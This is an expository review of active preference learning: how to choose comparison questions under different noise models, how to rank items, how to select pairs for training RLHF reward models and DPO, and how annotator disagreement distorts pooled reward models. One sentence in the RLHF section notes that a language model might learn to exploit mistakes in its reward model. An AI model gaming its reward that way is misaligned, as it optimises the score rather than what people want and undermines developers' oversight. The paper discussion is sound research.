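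The mistake also affects the next question. The learner has nearly ruled out the two lower weights, so its most balanced cut falls between 1.1 and 1.2. Summaries scored (6, 5) and (5, 6.15) make this cut, but they differ in value by only 0.05 for a reader with either weight. The learner expects 0.38 bits of information from the answer, but a correct calculation gives about 0.004. Each answer narrows the posterior and leads to an even closer pair.

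A pair of summaries that differ more would be more informative. Summaries scored (9, 1) and (1, 9) divide the possible preferences in the same way as the first pair, but the gaps in value are eight times as large. Under Bradley–Terry noise, they would have provided 0.23 bits instead of 0.0045. But a learner that assumes a constant error rate rates both pairs as equally informative.

More answers may not correct the overconfidence. Suppose a reader values one summary 0.2 points above another and answers 20 questions that test this preference, erring independently 45% of the time. There is a 25% chance that most of the answers are wrong. A learner that assumes a 15% error rate would then assign a probability of at least 97% to the wrong preference. One warning sign is a high number of answers that disagree with the final estimate, since a 15% error rate would produce only about three in 20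 on average.

The opposite mistake, assuming Bradley–Terry noise when the error rate is constant, does less damage to the choice of questions, because preferring pairs that are far apart in value does no harm under constant error. But the learner will give almost no weight to answers about near ties and will ask many more questions than it needs. It will also update too strongly on a mistaken answer to an easy question, unless it allows for lapses. If a designer doesn't know which model is right, it seems safer to choose questions as if errors depend on the difference in value, and to include a lapse rate in the update. This advice assumes that very different summaries aren't much harder to compare.

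### How information relates to later choices

So far the aim has been to learn the preference vector, but someone who builds a recommendation system mainly wants to predict what a person will choose. Pallone and colleagues therefore test the learner on an evaluation question, in which it has to predict the true answer to a randomly chosen comparison of n alternatives. They use *Fano's inequality*, a standard result linking uncertainty to the chance of a wrong guess, to prove that

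chance of a wrong prediction ≥ (H − information gained − 1) / log₂ n.

H is the learner's uncertainty about the evaluation answer before asking any questions. If the evaluation question has 16 equally likely answers, H is 4 bits. Five balanced questions to a reader with a 15% error rate provide at most 1.95 bits, so the learner must mispredict at least 26% of the time. With eight or more questions, the bound is negative and no longer limits the learner's accuracy.

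With two alternatives, the bound is useless from the start. H is then at most 1 bit, and subtracting 1 leaves nothing. Part of the problem is a simplification in the proof, which replaces the entropy of the prediction error with its highest possible value of 1 bit. Without this step, and with two equally likely answers, we get

h(chance of a wrong prediction) ≥ 1 − information gained.

After one balanced question with 15% errors, the improved bound puts the chance of a wrong prediction at 15% or more. A learner can reach 15% if the evaluation question is the one it just asked. After three questions, the learner may have gained more than one bit, and then the improved bound is useless too. Both bounds treat every bit as information about the evaluation question, but most of the information may be about other aspects of the person's taste.

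#### Predicting preferences among physics papers

Since the bound doesn't cover pairwise predictions, Pallone and colleagues ran simulations. They took 13,108 condensed-matter physics papers from 2014 and described each by the mix of topics in its text. They fitted a normal distribution to the papers and used it as the prior for the simulated readers' preferences, reasoning that physicists want to read about the topics they write about.

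One learner maximised information gain, and the other used a *knowledge gradient* policy, which picks the question expected to reduce the next prediction error most. This policy takes a lot of computation because the learner has to consider every evaluation question for every question it might ask. With 15 papers there are 105 pairs of each kind, so it makes 11,025 calculations to choose each question. With the same amount of computation, the information-gain learner could consider all the pairs among 149 papers. Pallone and colleagues gave both learners random subsets of 15 papers, so the comparison favours the knowledge gradient.

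In the main experiment, the readers erred on 15% of pairs. Each learner did slightly better on its own measure, but the two performed very similarly on both. The same was true with noisier readers and with more informative priors. Choosing questions for their information therefore reduced prediction accuracy only slightly, and it saves a lot of computation.

A learner can't do much better by targeting prediction errors directly, because an answer reduces the expected error on an evaluation question only if it might change the prediction. If the learner is 90% sure that a reader prefers one paper and the next answer will move this to 85% or 95%, it will make the same prediction either way. The question therefore has no immediate value for that prediction, even though a few more such answers might reverse the prediction.

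The two measures differed more on how many papers to show. Entropy fell faster with three papers per question than with two, but with noisy readers or an informative prior, prediction error fell faster with two. In the noisiest case, learners that showed three papers did not improve their predictions. Three papers were better only when readers made few errors and the learner started with little information about them. The simulated readers' error rates didn't depend on how close the papers were in value, so the simulations don't show whether information gain predicts choices as well when error rates do depend on closeness.

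### Putting a list in order

Some learners need to rank a whole list, such as X-rays by disease severity. In *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues (2024) study this task for a linear Bradley–Terry model. They consider it unrealistic to assume that noise in subjective judgments doesn't depend on how similar the items are.

They measure the *ordering error*, the share of pairs that the learner ranks the wrong way round. Their bound shows that the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. This is compatible with the slow rate for learning weights under Bradley–Terry noise because the bound assumes a list with no ties. Once the learner knows the weights well enough to order the closest pair correctly, further precision doesn't change the ranking.

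The bound depends mainly on the pair with the largest value of

p(1 − p) × standard error of the gap in value,

where p is the predicted probability of choosing the first item. This is approximately how uncertain the learner is about p. Their algorithm, GURO (Greedy Uncertainty Reduction for Ordering), asks about the pair with the highest score and then updates the model.

GURO gives more weight to close pairs than information gain does, because information gain depends on the *square* of the standard error. Suppose one pair is an estimated tie with a standard error of 0.3, and another has an estimated gap of 2.2 with a standard error of 0.6. Information gain is higher for the second pair (0.023 bits against 0.016), but the GURO score is higher for the tie (0.075 against 0.054). The learner almost certainly has the second pair in the right order already, so asking about the tie is more useful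 for ranking.

In a test with 200 chest X-rays and answers simulated from a Bradley–Terry model, the learner had to rank the patients by age. Choosing questions by information gain reduced the ordering error about as fast as GURO at first, but the error then levelled off at a higher value. Bergström and colleagues think this was probably because information gain avoided the pairs with the noisiest answers. In a second test, they trained the learners on the younger half of a set of patients and had them rank the older half. GURO and a Bayesian version of it again did best.

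#### Human comparisons

Bergström and colleagues also used existing human comparisons of 100 distorted images, 935 political advertisements and 6,072 faces. The learners could select only pairs that someone had compared, and they had to predict answers that the researchers had held back. On all three datasets, GURO was at least as accurate as the other ways of choosing questions, though the choice of method made little difference for the distorted images.

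The range of preferences the model could represent mattered more for the advertisements and faces. A model that used only shared features improved quickly and then stalled. TrueSkill, a rating system that learns a separate score for every item and ignores its features, improved slowly but kept improving. A hybrid model, which adds a separate correction for each item to the score from its features, improved quickly and didn't stall.

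In the models that used only features, choosing questions by information gain levelled off at a higher error than choosing them at random. The questions seem to have been poorly chosen because the models were wrong. If the features leave out something people care about, the learner may treat the resulting disagreements as noise and stop asking about those pairs. The problem was smaller with the hybrid model, which can attribute the disagreements to something it hasn't learned yet.

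Shared features were especially useful when new items arrived. After 10,000 comparisons among 3,000 faces, Bergström and colleagues added the other 3,072. The error of the features-only model rose slightly and that of the hybrid model moderately, while TrueSkill's rose sharply because it had no information about the new faces. These experiments show that GURO works with human answers, but they don't compare its noise model with one that assumes a constant error rate.

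### When random questions do as well

Keswani and colleagues' simulations of moral choices show how earlier answers can mislead a learner. Besides the noise experiments described earlier, they simulated people whose preferences change partway through, as someone's might while thinking through an unfamiliar moral problem. Some came to judge by a single feature, some began to consider more features, and some switched to entirely new weights. The learners asked up to 50 questions and then predicted 1,000 new choices.

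With five features, a learner that maximised information gain usually recovered well after people's preferences changed. When people began judging by only their most important feature after ten questions, within about ten more the learner overtook one that asked random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. The learner had chosen its earlier questions to fit the old preferences, and the answers still influenced which questions it asked next.

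Giving less weight to older answers would help, as Keswani and colleagues suggest. But if preferences haven't changed, this discards good information, so the learner needs some reason to suspect a change.

They also simulated people whose judgments a linear model can't represent. Some followed a decision tree, such as a rule that treats all patients over 50 alike, and others used features the learner couldn't see. When the model was only slightly wrong, choosing questions still helped. As more features were missing, accuracy fell and the advantage over random questions shrank. For people who followed decision trees based on only a few features, choosing questions was no better than asking random ones, and sometimes worse.

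A learner can look for such problems by mixing in some random questions and checking how well it predicts their answers. The questions it chooses to be informative are a poor test, because it picks them partly for being hard to predict. The check isn't very precise in a short session. With 20 random questions and a true accuracy of 85%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

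## Choosing comparisons to train reward models

Developers who train language models on human preferences also have to decide which comparisons to ask for. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the alternatives are a language model's responses to a prompt. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model might learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

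*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It takes the value of a response to be

β × log(current probability of the response / original probability),

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and adjusts the language model until these values fit people's choices. Both methods normally use the Bradley–Terry model.

### Features from the language model

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with a single weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer. Those numbers are the features, and together they form an *embedding* of the prompt and response. According to Liu and colleagues, the embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 in GPT-3. If the embedding stays fixed, the reward model is the linear utility model with more features. Anything two responses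 have in common cancels out, so comparing responses to the same prompt can't show whether one prompt tends to get better responses than another.

Each comparison tests one direction in the embedding, so a thousand comparisons can test at most 1,000 of the 4,096 directions in the LLaMA model. The reward model has to rely on its prior for the rest.

The model that writes the responses determines which directions the comparisons can test. If it writes ten summaries with the same facts in slightly different words, they form 45 pairs, but none of them tests a trade-off between detail and brevity. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, rule out this case by assuming that every prompt has responses that differ enough in each direction the learner needs. They recommend generating many responses and paying people to compare only the most useful pairs, since generating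 text costs much less than human labels. This works if the extra responses differ in new ways, but a model that repeats itself will mostly add near-duplicates.

The features can also change during training. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually train the whole reward model, including the layers that produce the embedding. A pair that looked like a balanced cut can then become unbalanced, even if the last layer's weights stay the same. The old answers are still valid, but the learner has to recalculate what it can infer from them. Most experiments on choosing comparisons avoid part of this problem by freezing the language model and training only a small network, or a single layer, on top of it.

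### D-optimal selection

With thousands of features, the learner needs a single number to summarise the Fisher information matrix, and *D-optimal* selection uses the determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. If the posterior is approximately normal, maximising the determinant also minimises its entropy.

With two features and two questions, the determinant is the product of the two p(1 − p) factors and the squared area of the parallelogram formed by the two feature differences. Suppose the learner has already asked about summaries A and B, which differ by 4 points of detail and −2 of brevity, and its best estimate is that the reader gives both features a weight of 1. The table compares possible second questions:

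| Difference in (detail, brevity) | Gap in value | p(1 − p) | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, −4) | 4 | 0.018 | 0 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.105 | 0.40 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The first question tests the same direction as A and B, so it leaves the determinant at zero. The second compares near-duplicates, and the third has an obvious answer. The best question compares two very different summaries that are exactly tied.

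However, a learner that asked only about exact ties would also have a determinant of zero. With equal weights, every tied pair differs along the line (1, −1), so the learner can't use these pairs to measure how strong the reader's preferences are. D-optimal selection therefore needs some pairs with a gap in value. If the learner can scale a difference along a fixed direction that isn't tied, the best gap is about 2.4, the same as for measuring strength.

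Finding the best batch of several hundred pairs would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues instead start with the information matrix for the whole pool. For each pair, they calculate how much the determinant would change if that pair had slightly more weight, then select the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it can select two pairs that test nearly the same thing, because it scores each pair against the whole pool and not against the rest of the batch.

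Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used existing reward models instead of human annotators to label the pairs. In each round, the learner drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and selected 125 to 1,000 pairs to label. They then tested how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

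D-optimal selection and a version that also counts information from earlier rounds did best on both measures, and their results varied less between runs. Both methods worked better with smaller batches, which let the learner update its features and predictions more often.

Comparing responses to different prompts usually improved efficiency further. The method that selects pairs with predicted probabilities closest to ½ improved the most, perhaps because nearly tied responses to the same prompt are often near-duplicates, while nearly tied responses to different prompts can differ in many ways. But the annotators in this experiment were reward models that score each response separately, whereas people may find it harder to compare a poem with a tax calculation than to compare two poems.

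### Concentrating on undecided pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal selection asks too many questions about pairs whose order is already clear. They want to predict which response in each pair people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the learner estimates one pair's reward gap as 3 ± 2 and another's as 0.2 ± 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the first gap is almost certainly positive, while the second could have either sign.

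Their greedy method therefore selects the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|,

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. This favours pairs that are both uncertain and close, much as GURO did for ranking.

In one of their examples, each of d features has its own pair, and the gap is ε for one pair and 1 for the rest. A method based only on the margin of error cycles through the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² questions. The greedy method drops the easy pairs once their order is clear, so it needs only about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, that is roughly 200 questions instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The calculation assumes that errors don't persist when a question is repeated.

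Zhao and Jun tested the method on human choices from the Anthropic data, with embeddings from a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. They selected 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy method predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal selection did well early on and then improved slowly. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly but eventually did about as well as the greedy method. This makes sense because early estimates are too inaccurate to identify the close pairs, so the first answers need to cover many directions.

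They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. On average, two larger reward models rated the greedy method's picks above those of all five other methods at each of three labelling budgets. The advantage over D-optimal selection was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Choosing near ties also worked well in a simpler simulation. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) gave 100 items random values and simulated noisy comparisons, some of which ended in ties. Its *Swiss InfoGain* method runs a tournament in rounds and pairs items with a high p(1 − p), so most comparisons are between items with similar estimated values.

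Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a fitted Bradley–Terry model took more than 17,500 to overtake it, and the reported 86% improvement in data efficiency is based on this difference. However, another passage in the paper implies a budget of only about 550 comparisons. The noise level is also unclear. Under the printed formula, the better item has a 73% chance of winning at a gap of 400 points, but the chance stated in the text is around 90%.

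Like volume removal, the method gives the highest score to a pair already known to be tied, so it doesn't calculate information gain, despite its name. The items have no features, so the comparisons provide no information about responses outside the tournament. The simulation is therefore better evidence about ranking a fixed list than about training a reward model.

### Choosing pairs for the final language model

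An accurate reward model is only a means to a better language model. Han and colleagues therefore choose pairs to improve the model that DPO produces. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the model's shortfall from the best possible result is proportional to

trace(I Σ⁻¹) / number of comparisons.

Σ measures how well the selected pairs test each direction, and I measures how much a change in that direction would alter the model's responses. A mistake in a direction that barely affects the responses therefore matters little.

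For example, suppose one direction has four times as much effect on the responses as another, and each pair tests only one of them. If a share q of the comparisons tests the more important direction, the trace is proportional to 4/q + 1/(1 − q), which is lowest when q is two thirds. D-optimal selection would split the comparisons equally between the two directions and need about 11% more of them to reach the same trace.

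Han and colleagues choose all the pairs before anyone labels them, while the language model is still at its starting point. Every response then has a DPO value of zero, so the predicted probability for every pair is ½, and the criterion favours neither near ties nor clear margins. The learner can compare the responses' features but has no information about which responses are better.

In simulations, this method did almost as well as one given the true preferences. Comparing the responses to which the original model gave the highest probability did much worse. In a test with film reviews and a GPT-2 model, Han and colleagues selected 175 comparisons in two ways. They either chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses, or chose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both ways led to more positive reviews than arbitrary pairs did for the same amount of change in the model.

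They also selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in the Anthropic data to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model. When GPT-4.1 compared responses with the dataset's preferred ones, this model won more often than one trained on arbitrary pairs. The language-model experiments didn't include D-optimal selection, so they don't show how much the new criterion improves on it.

### The case for clear margins

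Other studies get better results from pairs in which one response is clearly better. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 language models and compared nine ways of selecting one pair per prompt. A language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average counted as preferred.

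They used each set of comparisons twice, once to train a reward model and once to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the last column is from RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

| Method | How it selects a pair | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
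| InfoMax | Most uncertain probability of winning | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | Two responses that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest gap that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a 32-billion and a 0.6-billion-parameter model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax and DeltaUCB both use the learner's uncertainty, but they favour different pairs. Suppose the learner estimates the reward gap as 0 ± 2 for one pair of responses and 4 ± 2 for another. The chance that the first response wins ranges from 12% to 88% for the first pair and from 88% to 99.8% for the second. InfoMax selects the first pair because its range is wider, and DeltaUCB selects the second because its upper limit is higher.

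The language model improved more with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 selected at random. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the original dataset.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also favour large margins when choosing data for DPO. They argue that noisy labels cause *parameter shrinkage*, in which the model underestimates the gaps between responses. If random mistakes reverse 15% of the labels, a true gap of 2 is estimated as 1.2, and a gap of 4 as 1.6. To find reliable pairs, they combine several estimates of the margin into one probability that the preferred response is better. When they applied this method to repeated rounds of DPO, training on 25% of the new data improved results by roughly 3%.

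Random label reversals alone are not a reason to choose pairs with large margins, because they shrink a gap of 4 by a larger proportion than a gap of 2. The argument for choosing large margins depends on labels being wrong more often when the estimated margin is small.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that difficult pairs can make DPO worse. The researchers measured difficulty by training models on half of the data and checking how poorly they predicted the labels in the other half. Keeping only the easiest 50–60% of the pairs improved results for all four language models and both datasets they tested. On one common benchmark, their full method raised win rates by 9–16%.

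But the most difficult pairs in this sense are those where the model confidently predicts the opposite of the recorded choice, not near ties. Difficulty is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. This is 0.13 when the model favors the recorded choice by a gap of 2, 0.69 when it predicts a tie and 2.13 when it favors the other option by a gap of 2.

### Noise, capacity or different goals?

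If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the learner fits it well, adding near ties shouldn't make the estimates worse on average, because each comparison adds some Fisher information, even if very little. Labeling near ties can waste money, but if removing them improves the estimates on average, either the model is wrong or the learner fits it poorly.

#### Noise

A systematic bias in the labels could explain the harm. Suppose a judge scores responses consistently but adds 0.3 points to the longer one. This never changes which response wins when the true gap is 2 points, but the longer response always wins when the gap is 0.2. A dataset of near ties would then mostly teach the model to write longer responses.

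Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs to test whether mislabelled data explained their results. Reversing them didn't help, so it's unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but there could still have been a lot of noise. If 40% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 60% wrong. If the labels were coin tosses, reversing them would make no difference.

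The reason for a near tie may also matter. Two responses can be about equally good because they are almost identical, or because one is more helpful and the other more honest. The Bradley–Terry model treats the second kind of pair as very informative because the responses' features differ so much, but Shubatt and Yang found that people answer less consistently when a choice involves difficult trade-offs. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) proposes selecting pairs for which different aspects of quality conflict least. Training on this subset worked significantly better than training on all the data, which suggests that including some pairs with difficult trade-offs makes the results worse.

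#### Capacity

Small models may be unable to represent some distinctions that people make. Gao and colleagues tested this with models of three sizes from the same family. The model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. This is fairly good evidence that capacity matters. But the measure of difficulty also includes noise and unusual preferences, so the result doesn't show that near ties in particular require a larger model.

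#### Goals and training methods

*ActiveUltraFeedback* gives the clearest evidence that the best way to choose comparisons depends on the goal. DeltaQwen produced the best data for DPO and by far the worst for reward models. It always compares the same two models, so a reward model may learn to distinguish their styles rather than the quality of their responses. Different goals don't always need different methods, though, because DeltaUCB worked well for both.

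Clear margins also have an advantage at the start of DPO training. Every predicted gap is then zero, so each label pushes the model towards the winning response with the same initial weight. In 100 comparisons with a true gap of 0.2, about 55 labels push in the right direction and 45 in the wrong one, a net push of 10. With a gap of 2, about 88 push in the right direction and 12 in the wrong one, a net push of 76. Near ties should become more useful once the model can rank easy pairs correctly, which is consistent with Zhao and Jun's results for reward models.

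This suggests training on easy pairs before difficult ones. Gao and colleagues tried this order, but performance still fell when training reached the difficult pairs. Leaving those pairs out helped much more than changing the order. The title of *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) suggests that a different training method might make difficult pairs useful.

What counts as a small or large gap also differs between the studies. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from 30 models of very different quality, so a method that targets the best responses often compares two excellent ones and rarely includes a bad one. Its poor results may come from this lack of variety as much as from the small gaps. In a pool of responses from a single model, even the largest gap may be only moderate.

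Differences in goals and training methods seem to explain more of the dispute than the amount of noise, but none of these studies changes only one factor at a time. A direct test would use human labels for sets of pairs with equally large feature differences but different gaps in value, then train a reward model and a DPO model on each set. For now, a developer who wants to rank similar responses accurately has some reason to ask about near ties. A developer starting DPO with a small budget has better evidence for choosing pairs with clear margins.

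### When random selection does as well

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, random selection beat InfoMax and DTS for training with DPO. It also beat DTS for training reward models and scored only 0.019 below InfoMax, less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The best method improved the reward model by 0.339. Random selection achieved about 82% of that gain, but only about a third of the largest gain for DPO.

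Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models benefit more from varied data than from large differences in quality. Random selection provides variety without relying on an early reward model that may be wrong.

The training method matters too. Random selection did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, although it needed a large dataset. So a new selection method may look impressive with one training method and a small dataset but offer little benefit with another. Random pairs take no effort to select, so it makes sense to include them in any test of selection methods.

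### The cost of a wide range of rewards

Guarantees for learning reward models can weaken exponentially as the largest gap in value grows. A comparison with an obvious winner provides little information about the size of the gap, and many proofs allow for every comparison being like this. They do so by replacing p(1 − p) with its smallest possible value, which shrinks roughly like e^(−gap).

Zhao and Jun's more theoretical algorithm starts with a warm-up phase whose length is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)] for the pair with the largest gap. They also prove a lower bound on the number of questions, and the difference between this bound and the main term in their guarantee can grow at the same rate:

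| Largest gap | Better response wins | Warm-up multiplier | Possible ratio of main term to lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 19 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2,750 |

The ratios leave out constants and logarithms. The greedy method doesn't need the warm-up phase or any knowledge of the largest gap, but Zhao and Jun don't prove a general guarantee for it. Han and colleagues assume bounded scores, so the effect of a wide score range appears only in the constants of their bounds.

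If the learner has to measure a large gap directly, the number of comparisons it needs does grow exponentially with the gap. At a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 88,000 comparisons.

Choosing different pairs can avoid this. Suppose the learner has four intermediate responses between the worst and the best, with each response 2 points better than the last. It can estimate the five smaller gaps and add them up. This takes about 950 comparisons in total for the same standard error, and the number grows with the square of the range instead of exponentially. The method works only if the language model can produce responses of intermediate quality. Another way to measure large gaps is to use response times, as Sawarni and colleagues did in 2025 to avoid the exponential growth in error.

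If the learner only needs to know which response is better, one answer is enough for a gap of 10, because it is right 99.995% of the time. The learner can use its remaining questions on closer pairs.

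## Annotators who differ in preferences and in reliability

Most reward models learn from many annotators but treat every answer as if it came from the same person. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that three influential projects did this even though the people involved disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. People may disagree because some make mistakes or because they have different preferences, and it is often impossible to tell which from pooled answers.

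### Sixty against forty

Suppose 60% of annotators firmly prefer summary A, 40% firmly prefer summary B, and nobody makes mistakes. A then wins 60% of the pooled comparisons. The same would happen if every answer came from one Bradley–Terry annotator who values A 0.41 points above B, or from one annotator who prefers A but errs 40% of the time on every pair. Collecting more anonymous answers to the same question can't distinguish these three explanations, because they all predict 60%.

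Two other measurements separate them:

| | Divided annotators | One weak preference | One 40% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of the answers | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Same person gives the same answer twice | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| A's share if the features differ four times as much | 60% | 84% | 60% |

Repeating the question works only if the learner knows who gave each answer. If p is one annotator's probability of choosing A, and p̄ is the average over all annotators, then a person's two answers agree with probability

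1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄) + 2 × variance of p.

The learner can estimate only p̄ from anonymous answers. It needs at least two answers from the same person to estimate the variance, which measures how much annotators differ.

This assumes errors are independent. If the 40% had all misread the same sentence, they would probably repeat their answers too, so the learner should also ask them about other pairs with the same trade-off.

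### Constant errors in a divided crowd

If each annotator errs 15% of the time on every pair, the pooled error rate still depends on preferences. Let s be the share of annotators who truly prefer the more popular summary. The other summary then gets a share of the answers equal to

0.85 − 0.7s.

If each annotator errs 15% of the time, the share of answers that go against the majority's preference is 15% when all annotators have the same preference, 22% when they split 90/10, and 43% when they split 60/40. A learner that models the crowd as one person will attribute all of this disagreement to error.

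How the annotators split on a question depends on where it divides their preference vectors. Suppose all of them give brevity a weight of 1, while their weights on detail are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If one summary has one more point of detail and the other has 1.1 more points of brevity, 58% truly prefer the briefer one and the pooled error rate is 44%. If the briefer summary instead has two more points of brevity, 98% prefer it and the pooled error rate is 17%. As a group, the annotators answer like a single reader under the random preference model, with some trembles added.

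An answer can therefore provide a lot of information about the person who gave it and very little about the group. If the learner knows that the annotators split 60/40 but not which summary is more popular, one answer provides 0.39 bits about that annotator's preference but only 0.014 bits about the majority's.

The Bradley–Terry model has a similar problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of different Bradley–Terry annotators doesn't follow any single Bradley–Terry model. For example, half the annotators might value a long summary 4 points above a medium one and a medium one 4 points above a short one, while the other half don't care about length. The long summary then beats the medium one 74% of the time, and the medium one beats the short one just as often. Given those rates, a single Bradley–Terry model would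 predict that the long summary beats the short one 89% of the time, but it actually does so 75% of the time.

### What a pooled reward model recovers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to answers that depend on hidden context ranks alternatives by *Borda count*, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers an alternative to a randomly chosen competitor. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each alternative any score.

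Borda count can differ from the average value that people place on an alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. Including it raises the average value by 1.2 points but loses 80% of the comparisons.

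No algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B by 6 points and 40% prefer B to A by 12. Under Bradley–Terry noise, A wins 59.9% of the time, although B is better by 1.2 points on average. A would win just as often if everyone preferred it by 0.4 points.

The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average value are independent and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every alternative. This fails when some responses divide people more than others do. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of annotator:

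| Length of summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. Its lead is tiny because it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. A pooled reward model would therefore score all three summaries almost equally and hide the strong preferences of two thirds of the annotators.

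#### The set of alternatives changes the answer

When annotators differ, the choice of pairs can change what the reward model learns, even with unlimited data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types of annotator. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average value. The pooled model ranks the second response above the first if the third makes up 2% of the responses in the comparisons, but reverses that order if it makes up 4%. This happens because the first response beats the third more often than the second does.

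A learner that chooses its questions changes these proportions. For a single Bradley–Terry reader, this affects only how quickly the estimates improve, but for annotators whose preferences differ, it can also change the final ranking. A rule that favours pairs with predicted probabilities close to ½ will tend to select pairs that split the annotators, because the pooled model can't distinguish such pairs from near ties.

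Shirali and colleagues found similar reversals in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated each political group's values from its answers. The option that Borda count ranked first was only the second or third choice of every group, while another option had the highest average value. Changing how often each option appeared as a competitor also changed the Borda winner. They selected this question from a larger set, so the example shows that such reversals can happen with realistic preferences, but not how common they are.

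#### Detecting hidden context

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which several of the experiments on choosing comparisons used, also contains hidden context, because some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer for 4% of the prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness data for 52%, and one trained on both for 25%.

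They then trained models that predict a distribution of values for each response instead of a single score. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of the variation in value that the text explained was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. Scoring each response by a low percentile of its distribution favours responses that do well on both objectives. With a more flexible version of the model, this reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

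The predicted spread increases with both disagreement between annotators and each annotator's own inconsistency. The model also assumes that the values of two responses vary independently, which is wrong if the same people like both. A large spread is a good reason to look at the responses, but finding out why people disagree still requires repeated answers.

Knowing which answers came from the same person helps the learner even if it knows nothing else about that person. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same annotator to correct DPO approximately. If the gap in value between A and B averages 2 across annotators, with a standard deviation of 1, A wins about 84% of the time, and a model that pools the annotators estimates the gap at 1.7. The learner can partly correct this underestimate if it has an estimate of how much annotators vary.

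Even when every type of annotator has compared every pair, any DPO-style loss that leads to the right policy must ignore the pairs on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to use all the data should train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more resources.

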